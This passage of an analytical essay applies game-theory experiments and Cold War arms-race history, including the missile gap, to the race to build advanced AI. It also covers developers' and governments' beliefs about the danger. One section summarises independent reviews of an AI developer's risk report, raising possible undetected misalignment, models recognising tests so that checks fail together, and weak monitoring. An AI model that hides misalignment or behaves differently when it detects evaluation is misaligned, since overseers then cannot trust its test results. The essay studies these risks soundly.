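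Plous knew which game his subjects were playing, but a government usually has to guess which one it is in. A hostile rival may cooperate at first to win trust and exploit it later. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, studied this problem with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. In each game, each player was assigned by chance to be "benign" or "hostile", which determined their payoffs. In the final round, a benign player got $1 for mutual cooperation and 67 cents for exploiting a partner, and a hostile player got the reverse. Players knew their own type, but only the odds that their partner was benign.

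Participants also played a first round, with stakes ranging from a fifth to twice those of the second. This tested the political scientist Andrew Kydd's theory that rational, benign states can always reassure each other, however suspicious they are at first. In his account, they need a first test with stakes high enough to tempt a hostile state to defect, but low enough for a benign state to risk cooperating.

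The results supported Kydd's reasoning but not his optimism. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 percent of the players who cooperated in the first round were benign, compared with nearly 85 percent at the highest. Cooperation was therefore a more convincing sign that a player was benign when the stakes were higher, but fewer players were willing to cooperate. When players had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

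These players knew the correct odds but not whom they had met. The same ignorance stops everyone from cooperating in Schaefer and Sohn's model. An AI developer that paused for a week would similarly struggle to reassure its rivals, because a developer that meant to race could also pause that briefly without losing much.

### The chance of another round

According to Hampton, some people defect because they treat one dealing in a long series as if it were the only one. Experimenters can test this by changing the chance that a game will continue. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled 15 studies with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. Subjects in the repeated games played a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner until the game ended at random, and they knew the chance of another round. They then started again, usually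 with a new partner.

For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how many people would cooperate in the opening round:

| | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

A much higher chance of another round raises the cooperation rate by only about 14 percentage points in the first game, but by 61 points by the fifteenth. Beginners therefore look shortsighted when the game is likely to last and too trusting when it is likely to end soon. Many people correct both mistakes with practice, so at least some of this shortsightedness is not the fixed disposition that Hampton's argument depends on.

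Beginners' behaviour may be the better comparison for an AI race, because the race to build the first superintelligence can happen only once. Governments and companies have experience of other rivalries, but the people in these studies learned by playing the same game repeatedly, and they could lose the early games without serious harm.

Few subjects seem to have misunderstood how long the games would last. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó asked subjects how many rounds they expected. When the correct averages were 2 and 4, their average guesses were 1.96 and 3.81. Subjects also cooperated more in these open-ended games than in games with a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length. They seem to have cared about whether another round might follow, not just about the number of rounds.

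The prospect of future rounds was still not enough on its own to make most people cooperate. In three of the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed, the chance of another round was 87.5 percent, which made cooperation worthwhile with any partner who followed the grim rule. In one of them, the required trust was about 5 percent, and 86 percent of people cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. In the other two, the required trust was 29 and 35 percent, and only about a third did so. Each of these two experiments had just 20 participants, but in the larger set of studies, too, cooperation becomes common only when people need very little trust in their partner.

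People in these studies also cooperated less when they had more to lose from being exploited. The size of that loss affects how much trust cooperation requires but not the discount factor it requires, so many of them probably defected because they feared their partner would exploit them rather than because they didn't care about the future.

### Taking away the fear

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed this fear by having people play against a computer they knew would follow the grim rule. With the payoffs in this experiment, people should cooperate throughout if the chance of another round is above 50 percent, and defect throughout if it is below.

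When the chance was 70 percent, 76 percent of students and 74 percent of online workers opened with cooperation. About a quarter defected against a partner they had no reason to fear. This is probably the closest anyone has come to counting Hampton's shortsighted people. In the earlier example with Mo, a quarter would be more than enough to start a general war if he stood to lose 100 from betrayal, but far too few if he stood to lose almost nothing.

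The subjects made mistakes in both directions, though, so it may be wrong to call them shortsighted. With only a 10 percent chance of another round, defecting would have earned them more, but 10 percent of students and 26 percent of online workers cooperated. About half of each group cooperated at least once after defecting, when the computer would no longer cooperate. Only 1 to 3 percent, depending on the group, played perfectly in every game.

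Subjects also tried to guess which round would be the last and defect just before the game ended. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing", which became more common as people gained experience. It was a bad bet, because every round was equally likely to be the last and the computer punished anyone who guessed too early. A developer that abandons a pause because it thinks the decisive breakthrough is near makes a similar bet, though it may have some evidence for its guess.

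### Whether impatient people defect more

Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that patient people cooperate more in repeated games where cooperation can be sustained. But they cite only one study on patience, and most of these games would be a poor test of it. Subjects make all their choices within an hour or two and usually collect their money at the end. Someone who would much rather have ten dollars today than twelve next month has no reason to play differently from a more patient person, because all the money arrives at the same time.

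In *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*, Kim (2023) had subjects make all their decisions at once, then paid them for successive rounds at either weekly or monthly intervals. Those paid weekly cooperated more. The monthly group had to wait longer for the rewards of continued cooperation, so they valued those rewards less when choosing.

Duffy and colleagues found a link between cooperation and people's own patience, but only among those who scored low on a test of cognitive reflection. They suggest that people who don't fully understand a game fall back on what usually works for them elsewhere, so a patient person cooperates out of habit.

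People seem to defect more when they have to wait for the benefits of cooperation. But Kim's subjects knew when they would be paid, so better information would not have changed their minds, though paying them sooner might have.

### From volunteers to companies and states

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. The largest bonus in the AI race experiment was £5, and participants had two minutes to make each decision. Companies and governments have more at stake, more time and expert staff, who would probably notice that it's pointless to cooperate with a computer that never forgives. They can also talk to their rivals, sign agreements and send inspectors. But they have to estimate risks and payoffs that an experimenter would tell them, and their decisions may reflect internal politics as well as calculation. These differences could make them more or less prone to error than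 a student, and we can't tell from the experiments which. So we can't use the 56 percent of choices that were Unsafe to predict how often an AI company will cut corners.

The comparisons within an experiment are more likely to carry over to officials than the percentages are. If participants cooperate more when they have less to lose from betrayal, officials may too, even if they are more cautious overall. Experiments can also refute general claims. Some of Fernández Domingos and Han's participants played Unsafe when they knew the risk was high, so telling people about the danger does not always stop them from racing.

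Yoder and Haynes describe their experiment as an easy test, because a theory that fails in favourable conditions is unlikely to do better in the real world. Their argument is a reasonable objection to the claim that people with peaceful aims can always come to trust each other. It is less convincing when applied to diplomats, who might read a rival's signals better than undergraduates do, or might have learned to distrust those signals more.

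To test whether AI races rest on miscalculation, an experiment would need a setback that wiped out both players' earnings, whoever caused it. Players would have to estimate its probability from incomplete evidence, as governments do, and also guess what their rival believed. The researchers could then tell one group of pairs the true probability, a second group what their rivals believed, and a third group both. If only the third group slowed down, that would mean players needed to know the danger and also know that their rival understood it before they would slow down.

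## Cold War evidence on mistaken and well-founded arming

Plous based his claim that the superpowers were in a perceptual dilemma partly on a survey of the United States Senate. For the Soviet side, he used surrogates for the political elite, presumably because an American psychologist in the early 1980s could not have polled the Politburo. He also reviewed public statements by politicians on both sides.

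Researchers had usually treated the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, which differs from a perceptual dilemma as follows:

| | A's first choice | What A thinks B's first choice is | B's real first choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | To arm alone | To arm alone | To arm alone |
| Perceptual dilemma | Both disarm | To arm alone | Both disarm |

A arms in both cases, but in the perceptual dilemma it does so only because it expects B to arm. If both sides learned the truth, they would still be in a stag hunt. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis, traces this difficulty to the lack of an international sovereign.

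### Whether politicians meant it

Politicians risk nothing by saying in a survey that they would like both sides to disarm. Governments also said so in public, and did not always mean it. A Cold War paper published by the Nautilus Institute (2012) describes both superpowers making proposals that each knew the other would refuse. The Soviet Union could use the refusal to accuse Western governments of bad faith. Western publics could tell themselves that arms control was under way without deciding whether they trusted the Soviets.

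Not all American politicians felt obliged to sound keen on disarmament, though. In Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*, a report on the debate about freezing nuclear arsenals, the House Republican leader Robert Michel calls possession of a deterrent "a political and moral imperative" if nothing else can defend freedom. Charles Mathias, a Republican senator, pounded the table because the Reagan administration had produced nothing on arms control in 467 days. Given this open disagreement, it seems unlikely that every senator who favoured mutual disarmament was just being polite. But even Michel did not say he wanted America to be the only country with the bomb.

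A senator could also sincerely rank mutual disarmament first and still vote against every treaty on offer. Suppose mutual disarmament is worth 4 to her, mutual armament 2, and disarming while the Soviets secretly keep their weapons −6. If she sees a 25 percent chance of cheating, a treaty is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6, or 1.5, which is less than the 2 she gets from mutual armament, so she prefers to stay armed. A survey question about a world in which both sides have disarmed doesn't measure her doubt about Soviet compliance, which decides her vote.

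Plous's evidence on the Soviet side is weaker because it comes from surrogates rather than Soviet leaders themselves. The main dispute about the Cold War was over what those leaders wanted, which they knew better than their surrogates did.

Researchers in Australia later surveyed federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, the army and peace groups. Respondents saw a prisoner's dilemma between the superpowers more often than a perceptual dilemma, and often thought both countries were aggressive. This is weaker evidence against Plous than it seems, because the Australians were judging both superpowers from outside. If Plous is right, each superpower knew its own wishes but misread the other's, so an outsider who thought both were aggressive could have been making both superpowers' mistakes.

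### The missile gap

The perceptual dilemma is an error about aims, but America's best-known error of the period was about Soviet strength. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, many Americans came to believe that it was also well ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA expected in late 1957 that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs by 1960, and Air Force intelligence expected 500. By the end of 1960 they had deployed two. The first American ICBM was ready in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one went on duty.

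The CIA lowered its forecasts over these years, but not nearly enough. A secret memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists what each agency had forecast the year before:

| Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Army and Navy | CIA | Air Force | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 | At most 25 |
| Mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 205–235, a year later |

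The first of the later estimates dates from September 1961, and the second comes from an intelligence report on the State Department's history website. Even 25 was too high for 1961, since Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the true number as four.

The United States discovered its mistake from satellite photographs. In January 1961 the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, and his deputy looked through images from the Corona spy satellites themselves, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*. Soviet launchers were big enough to spot easily, but they saw none. McNamara told reporters in February what they had found. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, describes him reading the headline in bed and phoning McNamara in a rage. Day rejects the popular story that nobody had told Kennedy the truth before he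 took office. If Day is right, some of what looked like a mistaken belief was campaign rhetoric.

The American build-up did not slow once the fear of Soviet missiles proved groundless, which suggests that the fear had not been driving it. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had thought 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. Kennedy's science adviser suggested roughly ten times as many, and the general in charge of the bombers and missiles wanted 10,000 of the new Minuteman missiles. McNamara settled on 1,000, which one Pentagon adviser later explained as "a round number". Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, argued that the planned force was too large because it rested on the exaggerated estimates, and worried that it might provoke a Soviet build-up. He had little effect, according to an account on the website Weapons and Warfare.

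The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* gives a more optimistic account, in which better photographs allowed policymakers to "shift gears". This may be partly right, since McNamara could have ended up closer to 10,000 missiles if he had still believed in the gap. But the United States kept racing, building a thousand missiles after it learned that the Soviet Union had a few dozen at most.

There were respectable reasons to keep building missiles. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* argues that counting missiles was beside the point, because a country that will not strike first needs a force that can survive a surprise attack. Missiles suited this purpose better than bombers because they were less vulnerable and less prone to accidents. The Hudson Institute's *twelve nonissues and twelve almost nonissues* reports wide agreement among military analysts that the shift from bombers to missiles made the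 world safer.

A correct count of Soviet missiles should have made some difference to how many the United States built, though less than the size of the error suggests. For a rough calculation, suppose the United States wanted 100 missiles to survive an attack, and each Soviet missile had an even chance of destroying its target. Against the 200 Soviet missiles in the Air Force's forecast for 1961, the United States would need 200 of its own. Against 25, it would need about 113. Cutting the Soviet force by seven eighths therefore cuts the American requirement by less than half. Both requirements are far below 1,000, although McNamara also had to allow for what the Soviets might build later in the decade.

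The Soviets did build, and by 1969 their land-based missile force was larger than the American one, according to *A perilous sense of security*, although the United States always had more strategic nuclear weapons in total. In 1961 the Americans had discovered that they were ahead, so the Soviets now had good reason to feel behind. But the Americans had learned nothing about what the Soviets wanted. A country can correct a mistake about a rival's strength and still be mistaken about its aims.

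### Whether a build-up is the best policy

Although the original alarm was mistaken, McNamara's thousand missiles may not have been. *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (Glaser, 2004) judges a build-up by whether it is the best way for a state to protect its security and other vital interests. Arming is rational if the state's situation requires it, even if it provokes a war. A build-up that fits the situation badly is "suboptimal" and leaves the state less secure than it could have been. Glaser thinks only suboptimal races make war unnecessarily likely.

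This is a different question from the true-belief test. In a stag hunt, a state with good evidence that its rival will arm should arm too. Glaser would call that rational, but the race might still stop if both sides had true beliefs. A state can also arm suboptimally without any false belief about its rival, for example because a minister finds it easier to approve the air force's missiles than to refuse them. Domestic politics seems to have strongly influenced the US decision to build a thousand Minuteman missiles.

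Applying Glaser's criterion fairly means asking what the state could have known when it decided. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, separates whether a belief turned out to be true from whether it was a reasonable inference from the evidence at the time, two standards that historians tend to mix up. Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat, was right about Hitler's plans soon after Hitler took power, but Jervis sees no clear sign that Vansittart had more evidence or better arguments than the officials who disagreed with him.

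American analysts judged the missile gap poorly by either standard. Their British counterparts worked from very similar, perhaps identical, raw intelligence and came closer to the true number of ICBMs because they started from different assumptions. The American army and navy were also closer. In April 1960, a group of American analysts reported that they could find only one operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union, and officials responded by setting up a permanent working group. The Air Force, which would get the new missiles, gave the highest figures. Jervis remarks that estimates of an enemy's strength often result from a policy rather than inform it.

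### Why errors about aims are harder to establish

Missiles could eventually be counted, but Jervis thinks a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even with all the records open. Even what a leader believed about the other side can be hard to determine, because leaders say things for effect and sometimes form their beliefs to fit what they have already done. Their beliefs are also usually about probabilities, so a leader who thought there was a 90 percent chance that a rival was aggressive may have judged the odds correctly even if the rival was not.

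Historians also study wars more than peaceful relationships, so nobody knows how accurate the beliefs behind a lasting peace usually are. Jervis suspects that they are often no more accurate than the beliefs that precede wars, and that routine and constraint keep the peace instead. If so, finding many errors before a war doesn't show that they caused it.

He therefore asks whether the war would have happened without them. He thinks the Second World War would have, because Britain and France would have fought Hitler sooner if they had understood him. For the First World War, he doubts that the misreadings of other countries' intentions in July 1914 were crucial. The error that mattered was that everyone expected a short war. He thinks the leaders would have made concessions if they had known that it would last four years and what it would do to them. The First World War therefore comes close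 to failing the true-belief test, but because of mistaken beliefs about the war's length and consequences rather than about the enemy.

Jervis thinks states exaggerate each other's hostility more often than they underrate it. Leaders who know they mean no harm assume that everyone else knows it too. In 1950, when American troops were advancing through Korea towards the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson expected China to stay out because the Chinese understood that America was no threat to them. When China attacked, American leaders put it down to implacable hostility. Governments also notice threats more than concessions, which tend to be less dramatic. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War, for example, made little impression in Washington.

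Plous's account of two superpowers misreading each other fits this pattern. But we can't infer from a general tendency to exaggerate whether the Americans were exaggerating about the Soviet Union.

### Fear without bias

Suspicion can grow without any of these psychological failings. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) models two states, each of which is either greedy (it wants to expand) or wants only security. Neither knows which kind the other is, or how much the other fears it. States that want only security still build weapons if they are frightened enough, so a build-up could come from greed or from fear.

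Suppose a state starts with a 30 percent suspicion that its rival is greedy. Greedy states always build up arms. Half of the states that only want security also build up, out of fear. If the rival builds, the chance that it is greedy rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 46 percent. This inference is correct even if the rival is one of the frightened states. The rival's suspicion will rise in the same way when the first state builds in reply. Two states that both want only security can become more afraid of each other without either reasoning badly.

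Changing one number in this example gives Acheson's mistake. If a state assumes that nobody could be afraid of it, it will think that only a greedy rival would build arms, so a build-up will raise its suspicion that the rival is greedy from 30 to 100 percent. If it knows that any state in its rival's position would be frightened, the build-up is no evidence of greed, and its suspicion stays at 30 percent. Ordinary ignorance is enough to start a spiral, and bias makes it worse.

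Kydd's result shows that growing hostility need not come from misjudgement. It doesn't count against the perceptual dilemma, because a well-founded belief can still be false. Two frightened states in his model would have no reason to race if each knew what the other wanted. By the true-belief test, their race therefore rests on error, even though neither state reasoned badly.

States in the model can also hold back to show that they are peaceful. Weak states and states for which racing and war would be very costly are especially likely to do this. The gesture has to carry some risk, as the first-round stakes did in Yoder and Haynes's experiment. By this standard, a survey answer is very weak evidence. In Plous's own laboratory experiment, only actual cooperative moves won people over.

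### Races that reflect a real conflict

If Kydd's later theory is right, and peaceful states can always reassure each other, a rivalry lasting decades is strong evidence that at least one side is not peaceful and that the fear was justified. But Yoder and Haynes's results weaken this inference. Suppose, in line with their results, that one player in three is benign and that benign pairs fail to cooperate 70 percent of the time. Assume also that hostile partners never cooperate. A benign player whose game ends in failure should then lower the probability that the partner is benign only from 33 to 26 percent. Forty years of failed reassurance would be stronger evidence than one game, but not if the same misunderstanding caused every failure.

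Some rivals do want incompatible things. Tension between the United States and Japan rose through the 1930s, each side answering the other's moves, until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Jervis thinks this looked like a spiral of misunderstanding but mostly revealed a conflict that was already there. Japan was willing to risk defeat to dominate China, and the United States was willing to fight to prevent it.

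Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, make much the same argument about the nuclear arms race. They are responding to the claim that the United States should not build new nuclear weapons because other countries would match its restraint. They accept that the superpowers influenced each other, but found no evidence that the Soviet Union returned American restraint. Many of the former officials they interviewed quoted Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, on Soviet spending: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." One analyst calculated in 1969 that Soviet spending on strategic forces was $16–18 billion a year and rising, while American spending had fallen to $8–9 billion. According to the foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), the United States has misplaced its faith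 in agreements for a century, which would also be a miscalculation, but one that limited arming.

Brown's remark is good evidence that the Soviets would not have stopped if the Americans had, but weaker evidence that their aims were hostile. A country that has been far behind will keep building when its rival pauses, if only to catch up, and the 1969 figures come from the year Soviet land-based missiles overtook American ones. Trachtenberg and his co-authors also cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which concluded that the size of the Soviet build-up owed most to the needs of the Soviet arms industry. If that is correct, the Soviets might have built much the same force whatever they believed about the United States, and neither better information nor a settlement would have made much difference.

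They also cite an official American history of the competition, which found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and dismissed both sweeping claims about action and reaction and claims about "inexorable Soviet designs". On this evidence, neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a perceptual dilemma describes the whole arms race. Some American arming rested on a mistake about Soviet strength, and some of it continued after the mistake was corrected. Whether Americans were also mistaken about Soviet aims remains in dispute.

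### From missiles to AI

People who built nuclear weapons worried about accidents and about what the enemy would do, but they seldom feared that the weapon itself would escape their control. More missiles could therefore look like more safety, at a financial cost. An AI developer, by contrast, endangers itself by building. If the Kennedy administration had faced that kind of risk, learning that it was far ahead would have given it a strong reason to slow down and take more care. The missile gap may therefore understate how much an accurate view of a rival's strength could restrain an AI race. It still suggests that accurate information will not be enough where an industry, an armed service or a campaign promise also creates pressure to build more.

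AI developers and governments may resemble the leaders of 1914 more than those of 1961. By the time of the missile gap, both superpowers knew that a nuclear war would be ruinous, and Jervis finds it hard to see how the old kinds of misjudgement could start one between governments that knew this. AI developers and governments have no comparable shared understanding of how likely a catastrophe is. They could be misjudging how much the contest will harm everyone, as the leaders of 1914 did, and satellite photographs cannot settle that question.

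Satellites are also less help in judging the strength of a rival's AI than they were with missiles. A photograph can show a missile launcher, but a photograph of a data centre reveals little about how capable the systems inside it are. A false alarm about a rival's AI could therefore last longer than the four years it took to expose the missile gap as false. Some people suspect such a false alarm in current claims about China.

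Falling behind may also be more frightening in an AI race than it was in the Cold War. Once a superpower had enough missiles that could survive an attack, it could safely have fewer than its rival. Nobody has shown that a country with the second-best AI would have equivalent protection, and it would not if the first system to be finished decides the contest. A government that believes the first system will be decisive will see more risk in holding back to test its rival's intentions.

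Kydd's signals also work a little differently for AI. A state that pauses its missile programme gives up some security, so the pause is evidence of its aims. An AI pause is poor evidence of goodwill, because the state may only be afraid of its own system, and a hostile state could have the same fear. That may not matter much, because the rival needs to know whether the pause will last, and fear is as good a reason as goodwill to maintain it.

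Since intentions are hard to read, Jervis recommends policies that will not end in disaster if the assumptions behind them are wrong. For nuclear rivals, this meant combining firmness with reassurance, though he admitted that nobody had quite worked out how to do it. In an AI race, the closest thing to such a policy is a monitored pause that starts early enough for a state to catch up with a rival that cheats.

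## What AI developers and governments believe about the danger and each other

### What the builders expect

Some AI developers think there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will end in disaster. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an Axios conference in September 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". In February 2025, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent on Joe Rogan's podcast. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind declined to give a figure in an interview that July, but thought the chance was probably not negligible. In 2023, Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the statement as a reason to take the danger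 seriously.

These figures cover a broader risk than *q*, the chance that the first advanced AI built in a race escapes and ruins everyone. Things could also go really badly through a dictatorship or an engineered plague, and none of the speakers limited his forecast to the first advanced system. Someone who says 25 percent may therefore put *q* much lower.

Amodei has become more worried since, or at least more outspoken. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote in January that it was "deeply unclear" whether human institutions were mature enough for the power AI would give them, but he also said he believed deeply in "our ability to prevail". By September he was saying "We need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In a second report, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called the pace of progress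 a "warning sign" and admitted that he had not appreciated how fast it would be. Developers rarely admit a mistake this important, though his was about the speed of progress rather than its danger.

Researchers share the worry but disagree widely about how great the danger is. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Rendall and colleagues, who still relied on this survey in October 2026, add that 40 percent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Only about 15 percent of those invited to Grace's survey took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey is also old by the standards of the field. Still, the respondents disagreed despite having much the same published evidence,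 so many of them must have misjudged it, and nobody can yet say which ones.

### Why they build anyway

A leader who gives a figure like 25 percent and keeps building may simply value winning very highly, without having made any mistake. By the formula for the crossover probability, building alone at a 25 percent danger is better than a joint pause only if winning is at least a third as good as a catastrophe is bad. At 10 percent, winning need only be a ninth as good. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. People who would take that gamble have unusual values, but they need not believe anything false. Everyone else has reason to object, because the benefits would go mostly to the winner while a catastrophe would harm everyone.

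He may also think that somebody else will build the system if he doesn't, in which case most of the 25 percent doesn't result from his decision. Suppose his system would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and his only rival's would have a 30 percent chance. If the rival is sure to carry on alone, quitting raises the danger from 20 to 30 percent. If the rival has an even chance of stopping too, quitting lowers it to 15 percent. Counting only the danger, he should quit if the rival has less than a two-in-three chance of carrying on.

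An AI company with several competitors is probably right to expect them to carry on if it stops, but it could still be wrong about how they would respond to a proposal to slow down together. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. According to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and some of Anthropic's founders, but no chief executives. Signing is consistent with wanting a joint slowdown and doubting that one's own company could achieve much by stopping alone. But as the earlier models showed, people could want an enforced agreement while holding almost any view of the danger.

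The example above also assumes that the developer's own system is safer than the rival's, which is the belief behind Tan's saviour premium. A company that is wrong about this will think it is helping the world by staying ahead.

Or the frightening figures may be insincere. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, and an established company might welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Companies can also have reasons to play the danger down, and CBS quoted Amodei in September as saying that "For too long the industry lied" about it. Statements to colleagues are harder to dismiss as advertising. evhub (2025) adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* from a document first written for an internal audience at Anthropic. evhub thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned", meaning they mostly behave as their makers intend, but remains very worried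 about future ones. So at least some people inside the company privately hold the kind of view that Amodei, its chief executive, expresses in public.

If someone already accepts that the danger is high, building AI is a mistake only if they wrongly predict what rivals would do or trust too much in their own caution. If their statements about the danger are insincere, we can't tell from them what the speaker really thinks.

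### What the two governments say about the danger

American officials have mostly treated falling behind as the greater risk. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes this along with Vice President Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Hegseth was talking about military systems rather than superintelligence, but he acknowledged both risks and compared them.

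Other officials doubt that AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, has dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that events have all but disproved, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, described winning as a world that runs on American technology. That is a contest for customers, and a country that came second could try again the next year. Someone who thinks AGI is far off will see little danger of losing control of it, but also little reason to rush towards it.

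Chinese officials talk more about control. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, Baidu showed its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for new regulations and a licence before opening it to the public. ChinaTalk also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's assurance that China will not join in "unrestrained international competition". Beijing may have been thinking mainly of political stability, so strict rules on what a chatbot tells people don't show whether it thinks a later system might escape.

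### An outside check on one developer

Leaders' forecasts of catastrophe are hard to check because they concern systems that don't exist yet, but outsiders can check what a company believes about its existing systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI for dangerous abilities, has done this several times for Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, and that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm. The report calls severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely". If a model did have such a flaw, though, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that Anthropic's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The low rating therefore depends heavily on the flaw being absent, or on the model being too weak to do much with it.

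Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's October assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

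The reviewers describe their review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but asked for no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If risk is low only because current models are weak, that is little evidence about stronger ones. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. The second problem could make several checks fail at once. If two tests each miss a misaligned model one time in five and fail independently, both will miss it one time in 25. But if both fail because the model can recognise tests, both may miss it as often as one time in five, and a company that assumed independence would underestimate that chance by a factor of five.

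Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The same post reports that the company is less confident in its "low" rating for automated research, the danger that AI will speed up its own development beyond anyone's control, because models had become too capable for the best tests.

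METR also had doubts about that rating. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its earlier claim that this risk was very low. In the autumn, with much better access, METR agreed that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

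The public cannot examine most of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the reviewers had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but it means that competition keeps rivals and governments from seeing facts they would need to judge the danger correctly. Even the reviewers found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

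Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. If she is right, no developer has good grounds for being sure that the next system will be safe or that it will be disastrous. METR found that Anthropic's conclusion about its present models was probably correct but had too little support. The support it had will weaken as the models improve.

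### Whether Beijing wants AGI

The American fear of losing to China assumes that China is trying to win the same contest. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, disputed this before a US House committee in April, saying that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and that the security agencies want it too. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes the same case at greater length, describing competition over efficient models, widespread use, and AI in robots, cars and phones. Transformer attributes that commentary to Chan as well, so it is not independent evidence.

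Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied how the idea of the AI race took hold, concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

Johnson (2025) disagrees in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation. He thinks China's leaders want both breakthroughs and widespread use, and believe each helps the other. As evidence, he traces official language from a 2017 national plan to April 2025, when Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. Local governments have been more explicit. The city of Beijing helped set up an institute for general AI in 2020 and promised in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai announced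 a programme on it in 2025.

Part of the disagreement is about the Chinese term for AGI, which can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks but does not necessarily match people at them. The Politburo used the term in 2023, and a couple of months later an article in the *People's Daily* explained it in this more modest sense, according to ChinaTalk. Some of Johnson's evidence does not contain the term. He writes that a speech by Xi in 2018 "presupposed AGI ambitions", and he finds AGI-linked targets in the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025, but Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in that plan.

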